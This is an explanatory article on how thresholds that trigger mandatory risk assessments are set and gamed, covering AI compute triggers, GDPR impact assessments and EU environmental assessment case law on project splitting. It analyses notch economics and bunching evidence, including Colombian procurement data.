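# When a risk assessment becomes mandatory before deployment: how the triggers are designed and how they are gamed

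## What a trigger does, and three ways to avoid one

A risk assessment is a written study of the harm a project or product might cause and the steps that would reduce it. Many laws require an organisation to complete one before it builds, releases or starts to use something, such as a motorway, a database of medical records or a large AI model. Most of these laws impose this duty only when a case meets a certain test, called the trigger. The trigger may be a length of road, a number of risk factors from a list, an amount of computing power or a company's revenue. Some AI companies have also put triggers into their own safety policies, usually a particular result in an evaluation of what a model can do.

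Triggers exist because assessments cost money and most projects are fairly harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested in 2024, describes well-designed regulation as proportionate, meaning that the burden on an organisation matches the risk and the organisation has the resources to comply. The standard tool is a threshold, which the report defines as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. US labour law, for instance, exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties.

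Risk is hard to measure, so legislators use a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to rise with risk. Any proxy will misclassify some cases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, distinguishes two kinds of error. False positives are burdensome audits of companies or systems that pose little risk, and false negatives are dangerous companies or systems that escape scrutiny. People differ in which error they would rather accept, and moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

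A trigger must be accurate, easy to check, and able to give a result before deployment, since an assessment that starts after release comes too late to change the release. Bommasani and colleagues name three relevant practical properties: determination time (when a quantity first becomes measurable), measurability, and external verifiability (whether outsiders can check the figure). The number of people who depend on an AI model is a good guide to how much damage its failure would do, but nobody knows that number until the model is in use, so it can justify later scrutiny but can't start an assessment before launch.

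### Four kinds of test

| Test | Who measures it | When the result is available | How closely it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of risk factors | The organisation planning the activity | At the planning stage | Closely, if the list is good and the counting honest |
| Training compute | The developer, from its own records | As an estimate, before training | Loosely |
| Capability evaluation | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | After training | Closely for the abilities tested, if the tests are sound |
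| Revenue or spending | The company's accountants | Revenue at the end of the year; spending partly in advance, from budgets | Weakly |

A count of risk factors comes closest to describing the danger itself. European data protection regulators, for example, use a list of nine warning signs, and two are normally enough to require an assessment. But most of the factors are open to interpretation, and the organisation that decides whether they apply is the one that would have to pay for the assessment. In New York, firms decided for themselves whether an AI law applied to them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite this as a warning that such a law may fail through widespread "null compliance".

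By contrast, developers can estimate training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) early, because they have to budget for the machines, but it is a rough guide to danger. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators who use it at all should use it as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for AI after training, likewise accepts it as a "useful pre-screen". Brundage and colleagues give it as their example of a proxy going wrong. Early rules relied on the compute used in pre-training, the first and once dominant stage of building a language model, but reinforcement learning (a later kind of training) and the computation a model performs while answering then grew in importance.

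Capability evaluations test directly for a dangerous ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks in which capability thresholds trigger stronger security and deployment controls. Outsiders can in principle repeat these evaluations. But developers can run them only once the model exists, which is too late to govern how the training data was handled. Bommasani and colleagues also leave open which evaluations should be trusted.

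Companies already report revenue and auditors already check it, but it describes the company, while the risk comes from the model. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-size tests for this reason. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, showed that a small firm can build a very influential model, while a size test may cover a large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. Spending on a particular model is a better measure. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold at $100 million in training cost.

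Brundage and colleagues would rather define the leading edge by performance, so that it includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the state of the art. They concede that this has problems too, because a change in the pace of progress would change how many systems the definition includes. They also explain that legislators keep choosing compute, revenue and spending instead because these proxies, though imperfect, are easier to administer and communicate, and companies can predict whether a rule will cover them.

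Two legal devices make a numerical threshold less rigid. A presumption treats a case as risky once it passes the threshold, unless the regulated party proves otherwise. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Designation lets a regulator bring in a case that the threshold misses. The Act's Annex XIII lists other grounds the regulator may consider, including the size of the training data, results on capability benchmarks and a reach of at least 10,000 registered business users, and a scientific panel can issue alerts about models below the threshold. Brundage and colleagues suggest "triaging" for cases that pass the threshold but pose little risk, with technically knowledgeable regulators who can grant exemptions quickly. All of these measures reduce the predictability that made a numerical threshold attractive.

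### Splitting, redefinition and threshold-hugging

When a duty starts all at once, a small change in a project can produce a large change in what its owner has to do. Economists call such a point a notch. Slemrod (2013) gives the example of Jerusalem's municipal property tax in *Buenas notches*, a survey of notches in tax law. In one zone in 2010, the annual tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for a flat of up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 per square metre on the whole area of a larger flat. Exceeding 120 square metres therefore added about 1,682 shekels a year to the tax.

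There are three ways to stay on the cheap side of a notch.

- Splitting divides one project into parts that each stay below the trigger. Slemrod passes on an anecdote about buyers in Jerusalem who take two adjacent flats of less than 120 square metres and knock down the wall between them.
- Redefinition describes or classifies the same activity so that the trigger no longer covers it. When Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, the market soon offered a panel truck with glass windows and upholstered back seats.
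- Threshold-hugging means choosing or reporting a size just under the line, as when a town hall in Colombia values a purchase slightly below the sum at which stricter buying rules begin.

Slemrod himself distinguishes quantity notches, which depend on how much of something there is, from characteristic notches, which depend on what kind of thing it is. Threshold-hugging is a way to avoid quantity notches, and redefinition is a way to avoid characteristic notches. A trigger based on a list of factors can also be avoided, even if the list contains no number. Slemrod discusses the twenty-factor test that US tax law uses to separate employees from independent contractors. Many of the factors are difficult or impossible to measure, but over the years rulings make clear which combinations fall on which side, and then, he writes, "bunching will follow".

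A rule may permit one of these manoeuvres without anyone having used it. A project just under a threshold also does not prove avoidance, because people choose sizes for many reasons, including a preference for round numbers.

### A worked notch

Suppose a law requires a €200,000 assessment for every project above a threshold size. Each project has a best size, the one its owner would choose without the law. Shrinking the project below that size costs the owner €500 × d², where d is the cut as a percentage of the threshold. Squaring d assumes that owners cut the least valuable parts first, so each further cut costs more.

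| Best size (threshold = 1) | Cost of shrinking to the threshold | Net gain from avoiding the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | €12,500 | €187,500 |
| 1.10 | €50,000 | €150,000 |
| 1.20 | €200,000 | €0 |
| 1.25 | €312,500 | a loss of €112,500 |

Shrinking pays as long as 500 × d² is less than 200,000, so d must be below 20. Every project with a best size up to 20 per cent above the line will stop at the line or just under it. A project with a best size of 1.25 stays there, because a partial cut would lose money and still leave it above the line. If the best sizes are spread evenly between 1 and 1.2, the average owner who shrinks gives up about €67,000 of value to avoid a €200,000 bill, and no one assesses any of those projects.

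The width of the affected range is the square root of the assessment's cost divided by 500. Halving the cost to €100,000 narrows the range only from 20 to about 14 per cent. How easily the owner can change the measured size matters just as much. If understating the size on paper cost €50 × d² instead of €500 × d², the range would widen from 20 to 63 per cent.

Shrinking a project with a best size of 1.8 to the threshold means a cut of 80 points, which costs €3.2 million, far more than the €200,000 assessment. Two projects of 0.9 each need no assessment if the threshold applies to each separately. Splitting then saves money whenever the extra expense of running two projects (a second contract, a second company, duplicated staff) is under €200,000. An aggregation rule, which adds up related projects before applying the threshold, removes this gain because the parts sum to 1.8 and the owner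 pays for both the assessment and the split. Imperfect enforcement removes some of the gain. If the regulator detects one split in four, and then demands the assessment plus a fine of €200,000, the expected penalty is €100,000, so splitting saves money only if the extra expense is under €100,000.

Splitting a project, unlike shrinking it, need not cost more the further the project is above the threshold. At €60,000 for each additional part, and with no aggregation rule, splitting is worthwhile for projects up to four times the threshold, and it costs less than shrinking for projects more than about 11 per cent above it. An owner with a project 1.15 times the threshold would cut it into halves of 0.575, and nothing unusual would then appear near the threshold. Redefinition can leave even less trace, since the project may drop out of the records altogether.

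A gradual duty would weaken the incentive to shrink projects. If the bill rose by €10,000 for each per cent above the line until it reached €200,000, only projects up to 10 per cent above the line would shrink all the way to it, half the earlier range. Economists call this a kink. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the research, distinguishes kinks, where the slope of a person's choice set changes, from notches, where its level jumps. Pakistan charged income tax in steps until 2008, when it let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks instead. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) found that the clustering of incomes at the old steps disappeared and that the new kinks produced no statistically significant clustering. Slemrod attributes the survival of notches mostly to administrative cost, and adds that some duties are discrete by nature, since a firm either files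 a form or does not. Much the same holds for a risk assessment, though its depth can vary.

### Measuring the pile-up below a line

The model predicts too many cases just below the threshold and too few just above it. Economists call the excess bunching. To measure it, they sort cases into narrow size bands and fit a smooth curve to the bands that aren't close to the threshold. The curve estimates the distribution that would exist without the threshold. The surplus of actual cases over the curve just below the threshold is the excess mass, and the shortfall just above it is the missing mass.

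*Discretion at the Margin* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) examines public purchasing in Colombia. Public bodies there may use a quick procedure, with a five-day invitation and few formalities, for purchases below a certain estimated value. In records from 2015 to 2026, the paper finds 49,631 more purchases just under that limit than a smooth curve would predict. This excess makes up 86 per cent of all purchases in the last five per cent below the limit.

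In Colombia, the limit depends on the buyer's budget and changes every January with the minimum wage. The spike moved with the limit, which would not happen if officials simply liked round numbers. When the researchers applied the previous year's limit to the data, they found no excess at that point. They did find small spikes in kinds of purchasing to which the limit does not apply, apparently because officials use the figure as a convenient budget number. From these, the researchers estimated that roughly a tenth of the main spike had this innocent explanation.

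A weakness of the method is that the fitted curve is a guess in the range where bunching occurs. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (2021), a paper on the statistics of these estimates, points out that the data cannot reveal the shape of the undisturbed distribution there. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño therefore built a second comparison from bodies with larger budgets, whose limits are much higher. For the buyers where both methods were possible, the second comparison gave an excess of 41,165, about a fifth more than the 34,223 from the fitted curve. There is little doubt that bunching occurs, but its size is less certain.

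The gap above the line is seldom as clean as in the model. In Pakistan, people just above each step in the tax could have taken home more money by earning less, but Kleven and Waseem found that about 90 per cent of the wage earners in those ranges had not moved. This seems to have been largely because they didn't know the rules. In Colombia, the purchases missing between the limit and one and a half times the limit equalled only 31 per cent of the excess below it. The other 69 per cent must have come from somewhere else, and splitting is an obvious possibility. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño looked for pairs of similar purchases by the same body within 45 days. Purchases just under the limit were no more likely than other small purchases to be part of such a pair, and slightly more likely (by 0.6 percentage points, on a base of 2 per cent) to be part of one in which both purchases went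 to the same supplier. By this measure, splitting happens but explains little of the excess. The rest may be purchases that officials moved into the quick procedure from other routes because it was easy.

Bunching alone doesn't show whether people made the project smaller or only reported a lower figure. An official who trims an order adds one case to the spike, and so does one who writes a lower estimate for the same order. Telling them apart takes a second measurement that the person had less chance to adjust. Kleven and Waseem compared the incomes that wage earners declared with the wages that employers reported separately, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was a real change in earnings.

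*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2015) uses accounting ratios for the same purpose. Spanish firms with more than €6 million in revenue come under a special unit with more tax auditors per firm, though tax rates stay the same, and many firms report revenue just below that threshold. At the threshold, spending on materials fell from almost 80 to 78 per cent of revenue, while spending on wages rose from 10 to 11 per cent. If the firms below it had produced less, both shares should have jumped up. The pattern fits firms that hide sales, exaggerate purchases and pay some wages off the books.

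The second measurement in Colombia covers changes after the award, when the law lets a buyer enlarge a contract by up to half. At the higher limit, where open tenders begin, 46 per cent of the bunched contracts ended up above the limit after additions. This is weak evidence of gaming, because additions are common in general. Buyers made them to 49 per cent of bunched contracts and 44 per cent of contracts awarded just above the limit, a difference that could be due to chance.

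Both tools are largely missing for the compute triggers in AI law. Too few models come near the threshold to form a smooth distribution for comparison. A second measurement is also lacking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the US and the UK has set up an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report.

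## Data protection law: two of nine risk criteria

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), has applied since May 2018 to nearly every organisation that holds information about identifiable people. Under the GDPR, "processing" means doing almost anything with such information, and the "controller" is whoever decides why and how to do it. Article 35 requires a controller to complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it begins any processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. That phrase sets no numerical threshold, but regulators' guidance turns it into a count of warning signs.

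### What Article 35 requires

A controller starts with the general test. It has to consider the nature, scope, context and purposes of what it plans to do, with particular attention to new technologies. Paragraph 3 then names three cases in which a DPIA is compulsory:

- a systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
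- large-scale processing of criminal records or of "special categories" of data, such as health, religion or political opinions;
- systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area on a large scale.

The words "in particular" introduce these cases, so they are examples, and processing outside them can still be high-risk.

Every national regulator must publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA, and may publish a second list of kinds that don't. If a list covers services offered to people in several member states, the regulator must first submit the draft to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, for review under the "consistency mechanism". A public body may skip the DPIA if a law governs the specific processing and the legislature assessed the processing's impact when passing that law, unless the member state decides otherwise.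 A controller can also rely on an earlier DPIA for very similar processing.

The DPIA must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out measures to address those risks. The controller must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one.

Article 36 contains a second trigger. If the DPIA indicates a high risk that the controller has not mitigated, the controller must consult the regulator before it starts. If the regulator thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks, or up to fourteen in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can also use its other powers. It may pause this period while it waits for information.

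Regulators' guidance tells controllers to ignore planned safeguards when deciding whether they need a DPIA. A company therefore can't skip the DPIA by promising to encrypt its data, but it can skip consulting the regulator if it concludes in its own DPIA that encryption deals with the risk.

### Nine criteria and a rule of thumb

The Article 29 Working Party, the body of regulators that preceded the EDPB, set out nine criteria in its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), usually cited as WP248 rev.01. The table applies them to an employer that installs software to record every key its staff press.

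| Criterion | Illustration | Does the keystroke log meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | A company builds marketing profiles from people's browsing | Only if the employer uses the log to rate performance |
| Automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Software excludes people or discriminates against them | Only if software decides on pay, discipline or dismissal |
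| Systematic monitoring | Cameras watch drivers on a motorway | Yes |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | A hospital keeps medical records | Arguably, since the log will capture private messages |
| Large scale | A magazine emails a daily digest to its subscribers | Depends on the size of the workforce and the log |
| Matching or combining datasets | A firm merges data collected for different purposes in a way people would not expect | Only if the employer joins the log to other records |
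| Vulnerable people | Children, patients, asylum seekers, employees | Yes |
| Innovative use of technology | A door lock combines fingerprint and face recognition | Arguably, if the software analyses typing rhythm |
| Processing that prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract | A bank screens loan applicants | No, in the ordinary case |

The second step is to count how many criteria the processing meets. The Working Party says that in most cases a controller "can consider that a processing meeting two criteria would require a DPIA". This is a rule of thumb, and the legal test is still whether the processing is likely to result in a high risk. Processing that meets only one criterion may therefore need a DPIA. A controller may also conclude that processing that meets two or more does not need one, but it should then document its reasons and record the views of its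 data protection officer. When it is unclear whether a DPIA is required, the Working Party recommends doing one.

One of the Working Party's examples departs from the two-criteria rule. A hospital that processes its patients' genetic and health data meets three criteria (sensitive data, vulnerable people and large scale) and needs a DPIA. A doctor in individual practice meets the first two, yet the Working Party considers a DPIA unlikely to be necessary. The GDPR's preamble excludes individual doctors and lawyers from "large scale" processing.

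### Relabelling the keystroke log

The keystroke log meets at least two criteria. It monitors staff systematically, and the Working Party counts employees as vulnerable because they cannot easily object to what their employer does. The guidelines give a nearly identical example, in which a company that monitors its employees' workstations and internet use meets the same two criteria and needs a DPIA.

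Now suppose the employer changes the entry in its internal register from "staff activity monitoring" to "device security logging", and the stated purpose to detecting malware and stolen passwords. The software, the log and the people who can open it stay the same. The guidelines define systematic monitoring as processing used to "observe, monitor or control" people. The employer reasons that its software monitors machines, so this criterion no longer applies. One criterion remains because the staff are still employees, but the rule of thumb no longer points to a DPIA.

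This reasoning is legally weak. Purpose is only one of four things Article 35 tells the controller to consider, and the nature, scope and context of the logging haven't changed. The definition of monitoring expressly includes data collected through networks. The log will also contain private emails, which the guidelines mention under highly personal data, so a careful reader would again count two criteria. Even one criterion may be enough to require an assessment, but the employer decides how many apply.

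Counting one criterion instead of two also reduces paperwork. An employer that counts two and still decides against a DPIA should record its reasons, which an inspector can ask to see. If it counts one, the guidelines only require it to have assessed whether a high risk was likely.

The new label may be honest. Companies do search device logs for intruders, and a security team that never looks at individual performance can fairly argue that it isn't monitoring staff. But if a manager asks for the log in order to discipline someone, the data would be used for a different purpose. The Working Party gives this as an example of a change that may call for a DPIA, so the employer would have to count the criteria again, though it is again left to the employer to do so.

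### Elastic criteria

"Large scale" matters more than the other vague terms because it appears in the law as well as in the guidelines. Two of the three named cases in Article 35(3) depend on it. The GDPR doesn't define it, but the Working Party lists four unweighted factors: the number of people (as a figure or as a share of the relevant population), the volume or range of data, the duration of the processing, and its geographical extent. Group practices, chains of clinics and online pharmacies fall between the individual doctor and the general hospital, and each has to decide for itself whether its processing is large-scale.

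In 2018, when national regulators drafted their lists of processing that requires an assessment, some tried to define "large scale" by the number of people affected. The EDPB, which reviewed the lists for consistency, asked them to remove the figures and refer to the Working Party's factors instead. Otherwise, a company with customers in several countries would have faced a different threshold in each.

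A headcount also captures only one of the four factors. With a threshold of 10,000 people, a newsletter with 12,000 email addresses would be large-scale, but an app that had stored the movements of 9,000 people every minute for five years would not.

The EDPB's decision not to set a figure makes compliance harder to check. Companies could have gamed a figure by staying just under it, for instance by closing a database to new entries at 9,900 people. But regulators could have checked projects against it, and researchers could have looked for bunching just below it. With four unweighted factors, a controller can instead stress whichever factor makes its project look small.

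What counts as "innovative use" also depends on the date, because the GDPR ties it to the state of technological knowledge. The Working Party's 2017 example was a door that checks both a fingerprint and a face, and a company installing one today could say the technology is no longer new. The number of criteria met can therefore fall from two to one while the processing and its risks stay the same.

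Some of the criteria are much harder to dispute. An employer can't easily argue that its staff are not employees, or a school that its pupils are not children. A bank that refuses loans on the basis of a credit check can't easily deny that the check affects access to a service.

### Similar operations and splitting

Article 35(1) allows a single assessment to cover "a set of similar processing operations that present similar high risks". The Working Party's example is a railway operator that writes one DPIA for the cameras in all its stations. Different controllers, such as a group of towns that install similar camera systems, can also rely on one reference DPIA. They must share it or make it public, carry out the measures it describes and justify using a single assessment.

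This rule makes compliance cheaper for controllers with many similar projects. If a DPIA costs €20,000 and the railway has 200 stations, assessing them separately would cost €4 million, while a joint assessment would cost €20,000, or €100 per station. A controller that has honestly divided its work into parts therefore has little reason to avoid assessing them.

However, the rule is a permission and does not oblige anyone to add up related projects before applying the test. A retailer that profiles two million loyalty-card holders meets two criteria, evaluation and large scale. If it registers twenty regional schemes of 100,000 members each, it can argue that none of them is large and that each therefore meets only one criterion. A regulator could reply that Article 35 applies to a "type of processing" and that twenty copies of a scheme are one type. That reading is reasonable, but the article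 contains no explicit aggregation rule to support it.

Splitting a project into pieces avoids some criteria, such as scale, but not others, such as vulnerability, because every piece of a staff-monitoring system still concerns employees. The criterion on combining datasets applies to some attempts to rejoin the pieces. If the retailer later merges its regional databases with data collected for other purposes, in a way customers would not expect, it meets a criterion that none of the separate schemes met.

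A controller can also use the word "similar" to redefine a new system as one it has already assessed. It might rely on a DPIA for ordinary cameras to cover cameras that recognise faces, arguing that both are video surveillance in the same stations. The guidelines limit reuse to cases that are very similar in nature, scope, context and purpose, but here too the controller is the first to judge whether they are.

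### Fines, inspections and the missing denominator

A controller that fails to carry out a compulsory DPIA, or carries it out incorrectly, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Actual fines have often been far smaller. In 2020, Finland's regulator fined the water company Kymen Vesi €16,000 for tracking its employees' vehicles without a DPIA. The Dutch regulator fined the credit card company International Card Services €150,000 for introducing online identity checks without one, although the checks affected some 1.5 million customers.

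In a case close to the keystroke example, the French regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 in December 2024 over software that recorded staff as inactive when they had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a few minutes. The missing DPIA was one of several breaches, so we can't tell from the total what the fine for that failure alone would have been.

Even a small trial can require a DPIA. In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined a local school board 200,000 kronor, about €20,000, after a school tested facial recognition to take attendance in a class of 22 pupils. The board had committed several breaches, including the lack of a proper DPIA and the failure to consult the regulator. The trial needed a DPIA because the pupils were young people in the school's charge and the system processed biometric data with a new technology.

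These cases prove that some controllers skip compulsory DPIAs, but not that they manipulated the count, since ignorance of the rule or neglect would look the same from outside. The cases are also not a fair sample, because staff notice a tracker in the van and parents hear about a camera in the classroom, while a log that the IT department describes as a security measure is less likely to lead to a complaint.

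Inspections that do not start from a complaint give a somewhat better picture of compliance. In 2022, regulators from across Europe jointly examined how around 100 public bodies used cloud services, and missing DPIAs were among the problems they reported. But public bodies that buy cloud services are only a small part of what the GDPR covers, and this kind of inspection measures compliance without explaining why some bodies fail to comply.

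Research on the quality of DPIAs faces a similar difficulty. Controllers have no duty to publish a DPIA, and regulators receive one only when they ask for it or when the controller has to consult them under Article 36. Researchers can therefore study only DPIAs that someone wrote and was willing to release. Careful organisations are probably over-represented among these, so a study of published DPIAs may well overstate the quality of DPIAs in general.

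Very little is known about assessments that were never started. There is no public register of DPIAs and no count of the projects that should have had one, so nobody can calculate the share that is missing. In Colombia, economists can find purchases that officials priced just below the limit because they still appear in public records. But when a controller decides that its project meets only one criterion, the only trace may be an entry in its own record of processing, which the GDPR requires it to keep but not to publish. Regulators can demand these records, so they could draw a random sample and recount the criteria to estimate how often controllers undercount.

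### One European list and a common template

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. Its changes to the AI Act have moved ahead separately. The main change for DPIAs would be to replace the national lists of processing that requires one with a single EU list. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft in which member states revised the proposal, keeps this idea. The list of processing that needs no DPIA, now optional, would become compulsory. In 2017 the Working Party had hoped for common lists of both kinds.

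The institutions differ over who should control the lists. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would prepare them and the Commission would adopt them. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor welcomed harmonisation but wanted the EDPB in charge, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. Under the Council's June draft, the EDPB would establish and publish the lists.

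A single list would end the differences between countries. It would also leave less room for undercounting the criteria when it names a specific type of processing. If "recording employees' keystrokes" were on the list, for example, an employer could no longer avoid an assessment by claiming that the recording met too few criteria. A list of exempt processing could make avoidance easier, because the employer could copy the wording of an entry such as "routine device security" to describe what it does. The Working Party already warns that an exemption applies only when the processing falls strictly within its terms.

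Two other proposals would affect how much depends on the trigger. Under the Council's June draft, some small, simple businesses would no longer have to give customers certain information about how their data is used, provided that the processing would not count as high-risk under Article 35. The standard example is a craftsman's dealings with clients. The draft excludes employment, so the exemption would not cover the keystroke logger. But for the businesses it does cover, a finding of "not high risk" would remove this duty as well as the DPIA, which would make the notch larger.

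The other proposal concerns the definition of personal data, on which the whole GDPR depends. As White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026), the Commission wanted to establish that data are not necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. The digital rights group EDRi objects in *Omnibus Table GDPR* (2026) that proposals of this kind move the test towards what a particular controller can do. A software supplier that receives keystroke logs labelled with device numbers, and can't link them to names, might then argue that it holds no personal data. If that argument succeeded, Article 35 would not apply to the supplier's own use of the logs, however many risk criteria that use met. The member states rejected this change and kept the existing definition.

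The EDPB has tried to standardise the DPIA itself. It adopted the first version of its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) on 10 March and invited comments until 9 June. According to the EDPB's consultation page (2026), national regulators are to adopt the final version as their only template or make their own compatible with it. Controllers don't have to use it and may follow any method. The d.pia.lab (2026), a research group in Brussels, called the draft an important step towards more structured and consistent assessments. A common format should make DPIAs easier to compare and gaps easier to see, but it helps only after a controller has decided that it needs a DPIA.

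The Omnibus is not yet law. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's announcement that day, *Digital rulebook* (2026), but talks between the institutions can't begin until the European Parliament has a position too. Parliament's lead negotiators presented a first draft report in July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv's news item *Digital Omnibus* reported that Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right EPP. The heads of government had asked for a deal by the end of 2026. Until there is one, controllers continue to use the national lists and the nine criteria.

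## Environmental impact assessment: project size limits and splitting

The GDPR leaves each organisation to decide whether its own project needs an assessment. European environmental law, some thirty years older, gives that decision to a public authority and relies far more on measurable quantities, such as hectares, kilometres and numbers of pigs. Developers have had decades to respond to limits on these quantities, so there are now court rulings on project splitting and, at least for solar farms, counts of projects sized just below a limit.

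The basic text, the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014), replaced a 1985 directive. It requires an environmental impact assessment (EIA) before an authority approves a project that is likely to have significant environmental effects. The developer writes a report on those effects, the alternatives it studied and measures to reduce the harm. The public has at least 30 days to comment, and the authority must then reach a reasoned conclusion and include it in its decision.

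### Annex I, Annex II and screening

Projects in Annex I of the directive always need an assessment, apart from rare exemptions. Motorways and long-distance railway lines are in this annex whatever their length. Other entries have a size limit:

- a new road of four or more lanes that runs for at least 10 kilometres;
- a farm with more than 85,000 places for broiler chickens or 3,000 for production pigs;
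- a quarry of more than 25 hectares;
- an overhead power line of at least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 kilometres.

Annex II is longer and less strict. It covers wind farms, ski lifts, shopping centres and smaller versions of many Annex I projects. Each member state decides whether to examine these projects one by one, set its own thresholds, or do both. An EU review available on EU Monitor found that many countries use a "traffic light" system, in which projects above a certain size always need an assessment, those below a lower size never do, and those in between are examined more closely.

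That closer look is called screening. The developer describes the project, and the authority normally has up to 90 days to decide whether it needs an EIA. The authority must publish its reasons and consider the criteria in Annex III, which cover the project itself, its location, and the kind of impact it may have. A small quarry beside a nature reserve may therefore need an assessment when a larger one elsewhere does not. The criteria also include "cumulation with other existing and/or approved projects".

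An authority can decide that no EIA is necessary because the developer has proposed measures that would prevent significant harm. Data protection regulators, by contrast, tell organisations to ignore planned safeguards when deciding whether an assessment is required. The environmental approach gives a developer a reason to move a road away from a wetland before applying, which avoids the damage as well as the assessment.

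Extensions are harder to deal with. A poultry farm with 80,000 places that adds another 80,000 ends up with almost twice the Annex I limit. But Annex I covers an extension only if the extension "in itself" meets the limit, so on that wording the assessment is not automatic. The extension falls under Annex II instead, which relies on the authority to notice that the site has doubled.

### Bogs, a railway and a ring road

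In the 1990s Ireland set its thresholds by area alone. A new forest needed an assessment only above 70 hectares, land reclamation above 100 and peat extraction above 50. Under the forestry limit's aggregation rule, applicants had to add any adjacent land they had planted in the previous three years.

The European Commission took Ireland to court in *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96). The European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) describes projects the Commission had found below Ireland's size limits. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey counted 59 recent land clearances covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four each. Farmers had levelled the limestone with bulldozers, and holy wells and ancient field systems had disappeared. At Clonfinane bog in County Tipperary, peat extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. It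 had spread beyond 50 by 1996, when the question of whether it needed an assessment was first raised. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project in the country had ever been assessed.

Ireland argued that the Commission had not proved any abuse of the thresholds. The Court replied that the Commission did not need to, because the wording of the Irish law was itself defective and the directive aims to prevent damage before it happens. It held that Ireland had exceeded its discretion, both because its thresholds ignored the nature and location of projects and because nothing in the law stopped developers from splitting projects to get round it.

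Ireland's aggregation rule for forestry was inadequate because it added up only one applicant's land. One of the Commission's examples was Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,097 hectares. Thirty applicants with 70 hectares each could have planted nearly all of it without any assessment.

Nothing suggests that the farmers in the Burren were evading the rules. Someone trying to stay just under a 100-hectare limit would clear far more than four hectares. The damage came from many small decisions, so a rule against deliberate splitting would not have caught it. The Court's reasoning covers both deliberate splitting and this kind of accumulation, because it depends on the projects' combined effects, regardless of the developers' intent.

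*Commission v Spain* (C-227/01, European Court of Justice, Second Chamber, 16 September 2004) concerned a second track that Spain was adding to a 13.2-kilometre stretch of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona, with 7.64 kilometres on a new route around the town of Benicàssim. Spain carried out no EIA for the project. Its government argued that the work merely improved an existing line and that a link between two neighbouring towns was not "long-distance" traffic.

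The Court considered the whole line, which is 251 kilometres long. It said that if Spain's argument were right, a government could avoid assessing a long railway, either as a whole or in parts, simply by cutting it into short sections. The annex sets no minimum length for railways, so splitting the line did not bring it under a size limit. It changed the project's description from a long-distance line to a local one, so the case involves both splitting and redefinition. Spain also argued that it had acted in good faith, which the Court considered irrelevant.

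Madrid's case is a more typical example of splitting. The city was rebuilding almost all of its M-30 ring road and putting long stretches of it underground. Regional rules required an assessment for work on more than five kilometres of an existing road. According to the European Court of Justice's *Case C-142/07 Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the city had divided the scheme into 15 sub-projects, only one of which exceeded that limit. By some estimates, the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25 per cent.

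The city denied that it intended to avoid the directive. It argued that the annexes do not mention urban roads and that the scheme would benefit the environment. The Court rejected both points, since the directive covers roads in general and even a beneficial project may need an assessment. It also held that rebuilding a road can amount to constructing one if the work is large enough. By then the road was almost complete, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*, so the ruling came too late to change the project much.

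A national border can split a project without anyone intending it to. According to the Advocate General's opinion in a case before the European Court of Justice, the Austrian province of Carinthia decided in 2007 that a power line to Italy needed no EIA because the Austrian stretch was shorter than 15 kilometres. The Court ruled in 2009 that Austria had to count the length of the whole line.

### What national authorities still decide

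Under these judgments, a state may use size limits to decide which projects need assessment, but it may not rely on size alone. Projects that are likely to have significant effects together must be assessed even if each would be exempt on its own, and this applies without proof that anyone intended to evade assessment.

The Court has not said, however, how close two projects must be, in distance or time, for an authority to have to treat them as one. In the Madrid case it told the Spanish court to decide whether the 15 sub-projects belonged together by looking in particular at "their geographical proximity, their similarities and their interactions". Two road tunnels that open into each other are an easy case, but authorities in different countries could reasonably disagree about two wind farms that share a grid connection and have different owners.

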